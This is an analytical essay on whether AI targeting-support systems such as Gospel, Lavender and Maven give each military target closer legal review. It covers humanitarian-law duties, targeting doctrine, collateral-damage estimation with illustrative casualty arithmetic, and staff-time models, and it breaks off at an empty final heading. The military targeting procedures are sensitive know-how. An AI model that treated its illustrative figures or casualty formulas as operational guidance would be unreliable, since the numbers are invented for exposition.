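# Does AI Decision Support Give Each Military Target Closer Legal Review?

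## What must be checked before a strike, and who checks it

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or scores information and makes suggestions to the people who decide on attacks, but does not carry out attacks itself. Armed forces and some scholars say such software improves decisions about targets because, once a machine does the collecting and calculating, analysts, lawyers and commanders have more time and better information for judging each strike. Critics answer that armies use the saved time for more strikes, or manage with smaller staffs. The disagreement is about legal review, in which people check that the target is lawful, that the attacker has taken precautions and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

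Three systems come up often in this dispute. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an Israeli system that suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, also Israeli, marks individuals as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups, according to press reports. Maven is a US programme that began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video and is now a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) treats the American and Israeli systems, along with others from the war in Ukraine, as a sign of where armed forces are heading.

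### The legal duties

The rules come mostly from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept the core of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the advantage is judged at the time, a workshop that is a lawful target in March may not be one in April, after the enemy has moved out. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use and that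 a person is a civilian.

Article 57 sets out the duty to take precautions in attack. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it applies to staff officers as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in least danger. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after approval, someone must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A speaker at the 2021 Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), said the duty continues up to the attack and sometimes during it, and falls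 on whoever has the authority and the practical means to act.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also minimise civilian harm, even when an attack is proportionate. Suppose a large bomb would probably kill two civilians and a smaller one, just as available and effective, would kill none. Two deaths might not be excessive for an important target, but dropping the large bomb would still breach Article 57.

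Much hangs on the word "feasible", which the Protocol uses and never defines. A later treaty on landmines, in its 1996 version, describes feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military ones included, and many states read Article 57 the same way. The standard therefore moves with the situation. An air force with a drone overhead and two days to spare can check more than a platoon under fire, and so it must. It also moves with the danger: according to the CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal handbook from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, a higher risk to civilians generally calls for more care. Queguiner nonetheless insists that these are clear standards of conduct, worded flexibly because mistakes are inevitable in war. (Whether better software raises the standard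 is a separate argument among lawyers.)

The treaty sets no minimum time per target and no minimum number of sources or reviewers. Whether a staff took ten minutes or ten days to approve an attack does not by itself determine whether the attack is lawful.

It also does not require a lawyer's signature on every attack. Article 82 obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". The ICRC regards this duty as customary law too. But Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, points out that the wording lets each state choose the level of command. Armies used to consider a division headquarters low enough. Many now post lawyers to brigades, but small units under fire do not have one with them. The legal adviser is a military lawyer who advises the commander, and the commander decides. Dinstein names Israel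 as the one exception, since lawyers there can in practice veto a commander. Elsewhere a commander may overrule the lawyer, but Dinstein writes that having refused legal advice would count as an aggravating circumstance in a later war-crimes case.

### One planned strike, step by step

Suppose analysts suspect that rockets are being assembled in a two-storey workshop in a town, across the street from a block of flats. US joint targeting doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides the work on such a target into six phases. The phases overlap and repeat, and the cycle has no fixed duration.

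In the first phase, the commander sets the campaign's objectives, such as ending rocket fire on a port. Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts turn these into guidance on which kinds of target matter most. The operations staff and the legal adviser draw up the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force. Software can take over little of this work beyond summarising intelligence and forecasting enemy moves.

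Analysts do most of their work in Phase 2, developing the target. They open an electronic folder on the workshop and collect evidence of what happens there, how much the enemy depends on it, how quickly the enemy could replace it and exactly where a weapon would have to land. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, an approving intelligence officer can add the workshop to a list of candidate targets. The commander may then ask the wider intelligence community to vet it. Vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and take resources away from the riskiest targets. Finally, a board or similar body validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. It may clear the workshop outright or attach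 restrictions, such as a ban on certain weapons.

A decision-support system can take over much of phase 2. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the functions of such systems into describing, predicting and recommending. For the workshop, that could mean flagging lorries that arrive at night, forecasting when the next batch of rockets will leave, and proposing the building as a target in the first place. Nadibaidze and colleagues list satellite images, intercepted communications, audio, biometric data and maps as inputs. Matching all this by hand is slow and makes up a large part of preparation time, which is the staff time per target spent collecting, combining and calculating before anyone judges the result. Review time is the staff time per target spent judging whether the attack is lawful and whether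 to change or drop it. It includes the validation board's work, but also the time an analyst takes to ask whether the lorries might be delivering furniture, which is one reason preparation and review are hard to separate in practice.

In **Phase 3, choosing the means**, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapon would be effective, with what fuze and from what angle. A trained damage estimator then forecasts the harm to the flats. Both tasks consist largely of looking up values in tables and drawing shapes on maps, so software can do most of the calculating.

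In Phase 4, the decision phase, planners match aircraft and weapons to targets and brief the commander, who approves the plan, rejects it or approves it with changes. The legal adviser reviews the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them. Software can rank the targets, propose the pairings and draft the briefing. But the commander receives a prioritised list in which the workshop is one line, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the commander will study that line separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also remind commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective.

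In **Phase 5 (execution)**, planners at the air base and the crew check that the workshop still matters to the plan, that its coordinates are right and that they have positively identified it. A system that monitors the drone feed can alert them if a crowd gathers in the street. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies most strongly in these minutes, when the staff who know the folder best may be working on something else.

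**Phase 6: assessment.** Analysts study the damage to the workshop and the flats and recommend whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. The staff can also check whether its forecast of civilian harm was accurate.

Decision-support systems can thus be used in every phase. Blanchard and Bruun see this as their main difference from autonomous weapons, whose role they confine to the execution of an attack. They add that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can strike without anyone stepping in, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if people act on it. Protection against such mistakes therefore depends on how well people check the system's output.

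### When the target appears during operations

Now suppose a drone operator spots a lorry with a rocket launcher on a road outside the same town. No folder exists for it, and in twenty minutes it may be in a tunnel. US doctrine calls the response dynamic targeting, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect the lorry, determine its position and identity, and keep a sensor on it. In the "target" step, operations staff validate it against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. Then the crew fires, and someone checks the result.

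The legal duties are the same as for the workshop, and on paper so is the general standard of diligence, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it. But the steps run in parallel, and fewer people may be involved. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly all the steps by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval. For the most urgent targets, the commander may accept a higher risk in advance. The doctrine compensates for the lack of time by settling as many decisions as possible beforehand, including who may approve a strike, which targets qualify and how much risk is tolerable.

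Faster software looks most valuable for the lorry, because the staff can use the time saved on locating it to check who else is on the road. But the commander also has good reason to use that time to strike sooner, before the lorry escapes. The workshop will still be there tomorrow, so it creates no such pressure. If the staff hurries over it, the cause is more likely to be the length of the target list or the pace of the campaign. A claim that software gives people time to think therefore needs to specify whether it is about targets that may escape or targets that will stay in place.

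### How staff estimate civilian harm

A collateral-damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that a strike may cause. The American method is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides it into five levels: an initial analysis, a general analysis for precision-guided weapons, a weaponeering analysis, a refined analysis and a casualty analysis. Newer versions have replaced that text, most recently in July 2024, according to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). According to the same syllabus, estimators qualify through five days of training, or about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

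The estimator starts with a generous circle around the aimpoint. Its radius comes from reference tables that weapons experts compile for each type of munition. If no civilian building or protected site lies inside, the estimator can stop. If one does, the next level uses more specific information, such as a particular bomb, a delayed fuze or the shielding effect of walls, and the circle usually shrinks. For the workshop, suppose that the flats remain inside the circle through the first four levels. The fifth level then asks how many people the strike would hurt, and in simplified form the sum is

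casualties ≈ people per unit of floor area × floor area affected × casualty factor

The first term comes from population tables, which differ by type of building and time of day. The casualty factor depends on the class of weapon. To take invented numbers, if 800 square metres of the flats lie within reach, five people per 100 square metres are at home at night, and the factor is 0.25, the estimate is 8 × 5 × 0.25 = 10 casualties. By day, with two people per 100 square metres, it drops to 4. Striking by day is therefore a possible precaution, and finding such precautions may well be the most useful purpose of the calculation.

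A collateral damage estimate cannot settle proportionality. Its tables hold averages, but the flats may be sheltering three extra families who fled from elsewhere. The method leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently, which is a serious gap when the target is full of rocket fuel. Estimates can also err in the same direction for years. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, quoted an argument for recalibrating the process on the grounds that US estimates might be systematically too high in some cases and too low in others.

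Even a perfect casualty forecast would supply only one side of the comparison. Ten casualties may be excessive if the workshop has been idle for a month but not if it is about to send out rockets aimed at a city, and a population table doesn't show which is the case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore treat the estimate as informing the commander's judgement, and they rule out basing the decision on a mechanistic process or on casualty figures alone. Above a set level of concern, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Software that produces the estimate in seconds saves preparation time but doesn't make it easier to decide whether ten casualties are too many.

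### Four measures of scrutiny

Scrutiny per target means how closely people examine one proposed attack. Nobody can observe it directly, but four measures partly indicate it: the time people spend, the sources they check, the number of people involved, and the share of proposals they reject or change. These measures don't necessarily rise or fall together. We can illustrate this with a hypothetical targeting cell before and after it receives a decision-support system.

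| Per proposed target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 120 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Review time | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Sources that a person opens and reads | 4 | 2 |
| People involved | 5 | 3 |
| Proposals rejected or changed | 20 in 100 | 10 in 100 |

A spokesperson for this cell could truthfully announce that review time had risen by half, even though total staff time per target had fallen by about two thirds and fewer people now looked at each one.

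Each of these measures can mislead. The length of a review does not show whether the reviewer was reading or waiting for a phone call. Sources are easy to overcount. If software merges nine feeds into one score and the analyst looks only at the score, the analyst has checked one thing. Extra people add little if they all look at the same screen and each assumes that someone else has gone through the evidence.

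The share of proposals that reviewers reject or change is the easiest figure to misread, though it seems the most telling because it records what review changed. Suppose that reviewers only ever stop unsound proposals, and that before the system arrived, 25 in every 100 were unsound and reviewers stopped 20 of them, missing 5. Now suppose they stop only 10 in every 100. If the software filters out weak cases early, so that only 10 in 100 are unsound, reviewers are catching every one. If 25 are still unsound, 15 bad targets get through, three times as many as before.

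## What militaries and supportive scholars claim

People who defend decision-support systems in public seldom mention minutes of review or shares of rejected proposals. They speak of better decisions, which can mean several things. An officer who says that software improved the decision about the rocket workshop may be making any of four claims:

1. People gained time to judge. The software did the collecting and calculating, so the staff spent longer asking whether the attack was lawful.
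2. People had better information. The analyst saw an intercepted call that would otherwise have stayed in another unit's files.
3. Quality stayed constant as the number of targets grew. The workshop was number 200 on the list, and the evidence against it was as good as the evidence against number one.
4. The damage estimate became more accurate. The forecast for the flats across the street came closer to what the bomb would really do.

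Only the claim about time concerns how much scrutiny each target gets. The other three could all be true of a staff that looks at each target more briefly than it used to, so evidence that people have better information does not show that they review more closely. The improvements claimed might still save lives, since a reviewer with the right photograph for two minutes may well do better than one with the wrong photograph for an hour.

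### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) set out its procedure in a statement published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It was responding to press reports that Gospel and Lavender select targets by themselves, which it calls completely false. It says both tools help intelligence analysts find relevant material in sources that analysts have already gathered and assessed.

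If Gospel suggests the rocket workshop, the analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of the suggestion by reviewing the sources behind it and consulting others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The analyst then decides whether the workshop meets the legal definition of a military objective, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Neither can order a strike. An operational commander does that after hearing from officers of other professions and weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations.

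The IDF also says its procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis". For each strike, the staff must assess the expected military advantage and the expected civilian harm individually. On its face, this rules out approving every rocket workshop in a district with one decision, or fixing in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable for every target of a certain rank. Lavender gets a rule of its own: the IDF describes it as a general-purpose database, and a person's presence in it cannot be the only ground for treating that person as a target. (Some soldiers have told journalists a very different story.)

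Most of the statement concerns information. The IDF says the tools connect scattered data and direct analysts to the most recent sources, which reduces errors. It adds that the tools produce no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise have reached, so the claimed gain is in finding information. The IDF makes the claim about time in an answer to a frequently asked question, where it says technology allows personnel to "focus on assessment, verification, and decision-making".

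That sentence can be true even if review time per target falls. An analyst who works eight hours a day might spend six collecting material and two assessing four targets, or 30 minutes per target. If software does all the collecting, the analyst can spend all eight hours on assessment. But if 24 targets now arrive each day, each gets 20 minutes, a third less than before.

### Time to judge

Michael Schmitt, who teaches the law of war at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that a modern army collects more information than people can sort, and that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute significantly to mistaken attacks. By sorting that information, he says, Gospel and Lavender "free up time to assess the object or person more thoroughly". He accepts that the tools narrow what reaches the analyst, but says they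 do so by removing apparently irrelevant information, which leaves more attention for the rest.

The word "apparently" matters because if the lorries that visit the workshop at night are delivering furniture, the proof may be an invoice or a carpenter's phone call, and a system built to find rocket makers could easily discard both. Schmitt does say the benefit depends on the accuracy and reliability of the process behind the output. He also says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses either tool. He relied on press reports, official explanations, his own experience of targeting and long discussions with experts. His claim about time is therefore an inference from what the tools do. It's a reasonable one about how much time an army could have for review, but it doesn't show what the army does with that time.

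The United States had made a similar argument six years earlier, at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists ways in which new technology could reduce the risk to civilians. One example is the effort, then new, to have software pick out objects in drone video. The US delegation argued that analysts could then get through more footage and also "focus on more sophisticated and important tasks requiring human judgment". Time spent watching more footage is not available for those tasks, and the delegation did not say how it expected analysts to divide the hours saved.

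According to the same paper, better awareness of where civilians are could help commanders mark places that need additional review or higher-level approval before an attack. Closer review would then go to the targets that need it most. For example, a staff might pass 90 clear cases quickly and spend a day on each of the ten that lie near a hospital. This could protect civilians better than spending equal time on all 100, but only if the software recognises the ten.

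The delegation's clearest examples of technology giving people time to think are a robot that scouts ahead of a patrol and guns that protect a base by shooting down incoming rockets. Both reduce the immediate danger to soldiers, who can then wait and look again before they fire. Neither example involves decision support, and faster analysis of intelligence doesn't reduce anyone's danger in this way.

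The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts the part of the argument about information. In *Algorithms of war*, its advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023) report its view that tools which collect and analyse information more quickly and widely could well help people make decisions that reduce the risk to civilians. They are much more doubtful that such tools give people more time, and write that promises of more "tactical patience", the military term for deliberately waiting and watching before an attack, risk oversimplifying how targeting works.

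Stewart and Hinds think that people come to understand a situation partly by collecting the material themselves. The argument that software frees time for judgement assumes that staff can hand over this work without loss. An analyst who spent three days assembling the file on the workshop knows which source was doubtful and which details didn't quite fit. One who receives a finished recommendation has to rediscover these problems, and may not know to look for them. So an extra ten minutes at the end may not make up for the lost three days, even if the file itself is better.

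Before a strike, many armed forces study the "pattern of life" around a target, meaning who comes and goes and when. If children pass a targeted workshop on their way to school on weekdays, someone has to watch it on weekdays to find out. Software can review the recordings faster, but it can't shorten the observation itself, and Stewart and Hinds warn that old recordings mislead when people's habits have changed. Extra time also lets a commander find alternatives, including giving a warning or not attacking.

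In April 2025, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* turned this into advice. It recommends that armed forces using decision-support systems consider how to preserve tactical patience, possibly by deliberately slowing down at certain points. This advice would hardly be necessary if the systems automatically gave commanders more time. The ICRC concedes that AI can inform commanders better and that commanders can choose to take more time, but not that better information leads them to do so.

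### Better information

The claim about information has the best support, because researchers have studied how civilians are killed by mistake and can ask which mistakes a machine might catch. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 real incidents. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that had helped US and allied forces in Afghanistan track civilian casualties. The analysis showed that in about half the cases, the attackers had mistaken civilians for the enemy. Those forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target.

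On this basis, Lewis and Ilachinski propose several software functions that would give people information they would otherwise lack, while they can still act on it. Software could monitor the area around a target and alert operators when someone walks into view, since operators tend to zoom in during the last moments and miss people at the edges. It could detect that a drone is no longer following the car it started with. It could also identify a red cross or red crescent that a crew has overlooked, perhaps because an infrared camera shows colours poorly.

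This is mainly a claim about information, but an alert can also lead to closer scrutiny. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Lewis and Ilachinski think software could possibly support such patience by pausing an attack when certain risk factors are present. The pause would add review time where it is most useful, but it would also slow the attack, so a commander would have to be willing to use it.

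A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, illustrates the difference between having better information and having more time. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. Lewis and Ilachinski think that several of their proposed tools might have helped. But Stewart and Hinds quote the general in command of the region, who said that his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life. Clearer video and an automatic alert might have prevented the strike, but they would not have given the crew the days of watching that the general had in mind.

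Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries anywhere trying to field equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and they called what remained "a matter of will". Their study therefore supports a claim about what software could do, but offers little evidence about Gospel, Lavender or Maven, which armed forces acquired for other purposes. The observation is four years old and may be out of date in a field that changes quickly.

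### The 200th target

The claim about constant quality comes from Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar at the Hebrew University who has taken part in expert deliberations on targets that a system has found. He was speaking for *Targeting Tomorrow* in SIGNAL, the magazine of AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. He said Gospel provides around 200 targets in seven to ten days, while a team of 20 to 30 intelligence officers would need around 300 days to produce as many.

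The old cost per target follows directly:

20 officers × 300 days ÷ 200 targets = 30 officer-days per target

30 officers × 300 days ÷ 200 targets = 45 officer-days per target

The human team finds two targets every three days. With Gospel, the rate is 20 to 29 a day, or 30 to 43 times as high.

Mimran did not say how many officers work alongside Gospel. If it is the same team, it now spends between 0.7 and 1.5 officer-days on each target, roughly 2 to 3 per cent of what it spent before. These officers could then spend longer judging each target only if judging had taken less than about 3 per cent of their earlier working time. That is possible, because finding a hidden workshop may consist almost entirely of collecting information. On their own, the figures support a claim about speed, but they don't show how the officers divided their time between collecting and judging. They also leave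 out the lawyers and planners who deal with the target afterwards.

The figures are also less certain than they look. Mimran co-wrote two other accounts of the 200 targets, and the details differ. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), he and three colleagues place the targets in the war that began in October 2023 and write that the system did in seconds what would have taken numerous analysts several weeks. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Mimran and Dahan give the same comparison but place the targets in Israel's 2021 operation. Seconds and a week might both be right if one is the computer's running time and the other includes people's work on the results. Several weeks and 300 days are harder to reconcile without knowing the size of the team. The 30 to 45 officer-days are best read as a rough sign that the old method was very slow.

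Mimran's argument about quality doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Before a war, intelligence officers carefully research a stock of targets. In his experience, the air force uses up the valuable ones in the first three or four weeks. Commanders then ask for more, and a team that finds two targets every three days cannot keep up. "And then you settle," he told AFCEA, meaning that officers accept weaker intelligence. He said that he had seen such targets lead to violations of the law, and that an operation loses legitimacy because of them. He argued that officers using Gospel don't have to settle, because the first target and the 200th are of essentially the same quality.

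This may be the supporters' best argument, because it addresses a real failure of human staffs and doesn't depend on anyone spending more time on each target. If staffs used to bomb on thin evidence by the fifth week, a tool that keeps the evidence at its first-week standard protects civilians even when review gets no closer.

This argument has two gaps. First, quality can stay constant without being high. At a steady error rate of one in 20, 200 suggestions contain ten mistakes and 2,000 contain a hundred, and reviewers have to catch all of them. Second, a target's quality depends on its military importance as well as on the evidence that it is military. Software may keep that evidence equally strong from target to target, but it can't keep the targets equally important. Once the headquarters and large depots are gone, the remaining targets are likely to matter less, and the proportionality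 rule then allows less harm to civilians. The 200th target may therefore need closer legal review than the first.

The people who check the list also don't behave as consistently as a machine might. Mimran himself warned that operators can come to feel they must follow the system and explain themselves when they don't. If superiors punish a mistake more harshly when the operator went against the software, he added, the team may think less critically. His claim about quality concerns what the system produces, not how closely people review each target, and his warning gives a reason to expect less scrutiny.

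### Damage estimates

In its 2018 paper, the United States said that software had already cut the time needed for a damage estimate from hours or days to minutes. One of the sources it cited is a *Washington Post* article from February 2003, so much of this gain is older than today's AI. The United States added that more sophisticated models could predict where civilians are and what a weapon would do more accurately, and "more quickly and more often". The United States (2020) included better assessments of this kind in its list again when the talks resumed two years later.

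How often staff can make estimates may matter as much as how accurate the estimates are. If an estimate for the workshop takes six hours, the staff will make one and perhaps a second. If it takes five minutes, they can compare a dozen combinations of bomb, angle and time of day within an hour, choose the one that spares the flats, and repeat the estimate just before the strike. Speed can help with precautions in this way, but only if someone asks for the additional estimates. The reviewer then has more options to consider, but won't necessarily spend longer considering them.

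Accuracy is harder to achieve. Lewis and Ilachinski list severe weaknesses in the existing method. An estimate describes a single moment, and they found no standard process for checking whether anything had changed before the attack. Its population averages can miss families hiding in buildings that the attacker believes to be empty. Armed forces also did not correct their models against the results of actual strikes. Running such a model faster would not fix its errors, so they suggest that software compare the images behind the estimate with fresh ones and point out differences, such as extra cars beside a building.

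Even a perfect forecast wouldn't help with the mistaken identifications that made up half of the Afghan cases. If the staff has mistaken carpenters in the workshop for the enemy, the estimate will include the people in the flats but not the carpenters.

This claim hardly applies to the two Israeli systems. According to Schmitt's Lieber Institute article, neither Gospel nor Lavender estimates collateral damage; the staff does that later. He does see an indirect benefit, because an analyst who knows that the rockets are in the north end of the cellar, and not just somewhere in the building, can help planners pick a smaller bomb and a better aimpoint.

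### How much the statements can prove

An official statement is good evidence of an armed force's rules and of what it intends, or at least wants others to think it intends. The IDF has written that an analyst must examine the basis of every suggestion, which gives outsiders a standard for judging the conduct that soldiers describe. If analysts approved suggestions without opening the sources, they broke the army's own procedure, and outsiders can conclude this without settling a question of international law.

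The rules alone are not evidence of how people follow them, since an analyst can spend two hours or one minute examining the basis of a suggestion. The IDF updated its statement more than two years after first publishing it, but the current version still omits review times, the share of suggestions that analysts rejected and the number of staff. Mimran and Dahan come closest to providing such details when they describe a "target room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers go over each proposal and at times reject one, which could mean one in five or one in 500.

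The IDF was defending itself against accusations of unlawful killing, and the US delegation ended its paper by urging states not to stigmatise or ban the technology. Those aims don't make their claims false, but they do make the missing figures more noticeable, since a high rejection rate would have helped both. There may be a sound reason for keeping some of these numbers secret, because an enemy could learn from staffing levels how many targets an army can handle. It's harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing what share of Gospel's suggestions analysts rejected in 2021 and in 2024.

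## When saved time becomes closer review, and when it does not

The figures that armed forces leave out would go a long way towards settling whether software gives people more time to judge each target. Even without them, we can work out what would have to be true. The argument needs four premises:

1. The software saves preparation time.
2. The saving reaches the people who review targets.
3. The armed force doesn't use it up by taking on more targets or employing fewer people.
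4. More time and better information improve people's judgement.

Schmitt, the IDF and the US delegation argue mostly for the first and last of these. The middle two concern how an army uses its time, which software does not determine.

### How much time the software saves

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as writing that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". That counts only the computer's time. The time people still spend preparing a target with the software matters more here, and it depends on how far they trust the software.

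In *Israel's Targeting AI*, an early article on Gospel, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute in London expected commanders to want a good deal of cross-checking by people, which would cancel part of the time saved. Sylvia also reported the IDF's stated goal of a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. If the analyst works through the raw material without seeing Gospel's answer, a match is good evidence for the recommendation, but the army saves no time on that target because the analyst has done the old job in full. If the analyst starts from Gospel's answer and looks for material that fits it, the army saves a lot of time, but the match proves little. So the software probably saves preparation time, but the saving is largest when people do little checking.

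### The arithmetic

Suppose a targeting staff has H hours a week for N proposed targets, and each target takes p hours of preparation and r hours of review. If the staff uses all its time, then

N(p + r) = H

Software now cuts preparation from p hours to q. If N′ targets arrive each week, each gets H/N′ − q hours of review. This is more than the old r only while

N′/N < (p + r)/(q + r)

The right-hand side is the factor by which total staff time per target would shrink if reviews stayed as long as before. If the number of targets grows by less than this factor, staff have time for longer reviews, but if it grows by more, reviews get shorter.

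Suppose the staff has 100 hours a week and each target needs 8 hours of preparation and 2 of review, so the staff handles 10 targets a week. Software then cuts preparation to 1 hour per target. The break-even factor is 10/3, or about 33 targets a week. The last column of the table adds a separate group of lawyers who together have 40 hours a week.

| Targets per week | Staff review per target | Total staff review | Lawyer time per target |
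|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before the software | 2 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 9 hours | 90 hours | 4 hours |
| 33 | about 2 hours | 67 hours | just over 72 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour | 50 hours | 48 minutes |
| 100 | none | none | 24 minutes |

In the row with 50 targets, the staff spend half their time on review, up from a fifth. They therefore concentrate more on assessment, as the IDF says its personnel can, but each target gets half as much review as before. At anywhere from 34 to 79 targets a week, the staff spend more total time on review than before but less on each target.

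There is a limit to how far better software can raise the break-even point. If preparation took no time at all, the factor in this example would be 10/2, or 5, and reviews would still fall below two hours beyond 50 targets a week. If a staff had always spent 2 hours preparing and 8 reviewing, its reviews would start to shrink once the number of targets had grown by a quarter, even with instant preparation.

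Cutting staff has the same effect as adding targets. At 10 targets a week, 30 staff-hours are enough to keep the two-hour review, so the army could cut staff time by 70 per cent without reviews falling below two hours. But smaller changes can add up. If the army either halves the staff or doubles the targets, each target gets 4 hours of review. If it does both, each gets 50/20 − 1 = 1.5 hours, less than before the software arrived. Armies sometimes value a smaller staff for its own sake. As an example of what Maven can do, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a US Army corps that needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

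### Why the saving may not reach the lawyers

The formula wrongly treats all staff-hours as interchangeable. In the table, the software makes the analysts faster, but the lawyers still have only 40 hours a week. Even in the best case, with 10 targets, the analysts save 70 hours while the lawyers still spend four hours on each target. With 33 targets, the lawyers would need 132 hours a week to spend four hours on each, more than three times what they have. Software may also save lawyers time, for instance by finding the relevant page in a long folder, and a well-organised folder is quicker to judge. But this is a separate saving that needs its own evidence.

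The obvious remedy is to move analysts from finding targets to checking them, though they can do only part of that work and can't replace lawyers. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) recommends that the person who locates a target with the help of AI should not be the one who authorises the attack, so that someone looks at the case afresh. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, says American practice for urgent targets already follows this logic. The separation protects independent judgement, but it also leaves the saved time with the people who find targets unless a commander reassigns posts.

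Sylvia's two articles about Israel show that lawyers can check every target, as required, without examining each one rigorously. In the earlier one, Sylvia wrote that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, Sylvia thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were. If twelve lawyers each worked ten hours to review 300 targets, they would have 24 minutes for each target, with no time left for meetings or questions.

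### Why commanders may choose more strikes

A commander could still choose 10 targets over 50, but there are good military reasons to want more. A rocket workshop that survives this week may supply next week's rockets, and the commander will have to answer for the people those rockets kill. Talbert concedes that slowness can be fatal in a war between major powers.

Saved time can also fail to become closer review for worse reasons. A headquarters can count the targets it struck yesterday, but not the civilians who are alive because a lawyer took another hour. Talbert argues that speed easily takes priority when superiors measure momentum and nobody measures deliberation, and that staffs then come to treat human judgement as a bottleneck. During the Iran war, Sylvia told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

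Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power found many new uses. Shay's *The Jevons Paradox and the Economy of Drone Strikes* applied this idea to American drones after a strike in May 2016 killed the leader of the Afghan Taliban and his civilian taxi driver. In Shay's example, a cruise missile would kill a militant leader and 20 civilians, while a drone would kill the same leader and 10 civilians. Because each strike now kills fewer civilians, leaders also approve attacks on lesser figures they would previously have left alone. One extra drone strike that kills 10 civilians brings the toll back to 20, and a second raises it to 30.

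Shay's argument is about civilian lives per strike, but it also applies to staff time. With a two-hour review, a target in the worked example used to take ten staff-hours and now takes three. If commanders respond by asking for twice as many targets, each one can get four hours of review. If they ask for five times as many, each gets one hour. A rebound that uses up only part of the saved time would still leave more time to review each target than before. The outcome depends on how strongly commanders respond, which Shay assumes but does not measure.

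A rebound can also occur in preparation. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, points out that cheap sensors have made intelligence cheaper and so increased demand for it. A staff that used to have one drone video of the workshop may now have footage from six cameras and feel obliged to go through all of it. Doing so may well improve the folder, but it also takes up some of the time the software saved, so q ends up higher than the vendor's sales material suggested.

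Israel wanted more targets from the start. According to Sylvia's first article, it announced a targeting directorate in 2019, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build up a stock of targets before the next war so that the air force would not run out again. An organisation set up to end a shortage of targets will naturally use faster preparation to produce more of them. In the later article, Sylvia concluded that Israel used AI to "expand and expedite" targeting and not to refine it, but conceded that outsiders could not fully verify the press reports without access to the systems.

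### Scarce capacity as a restraint

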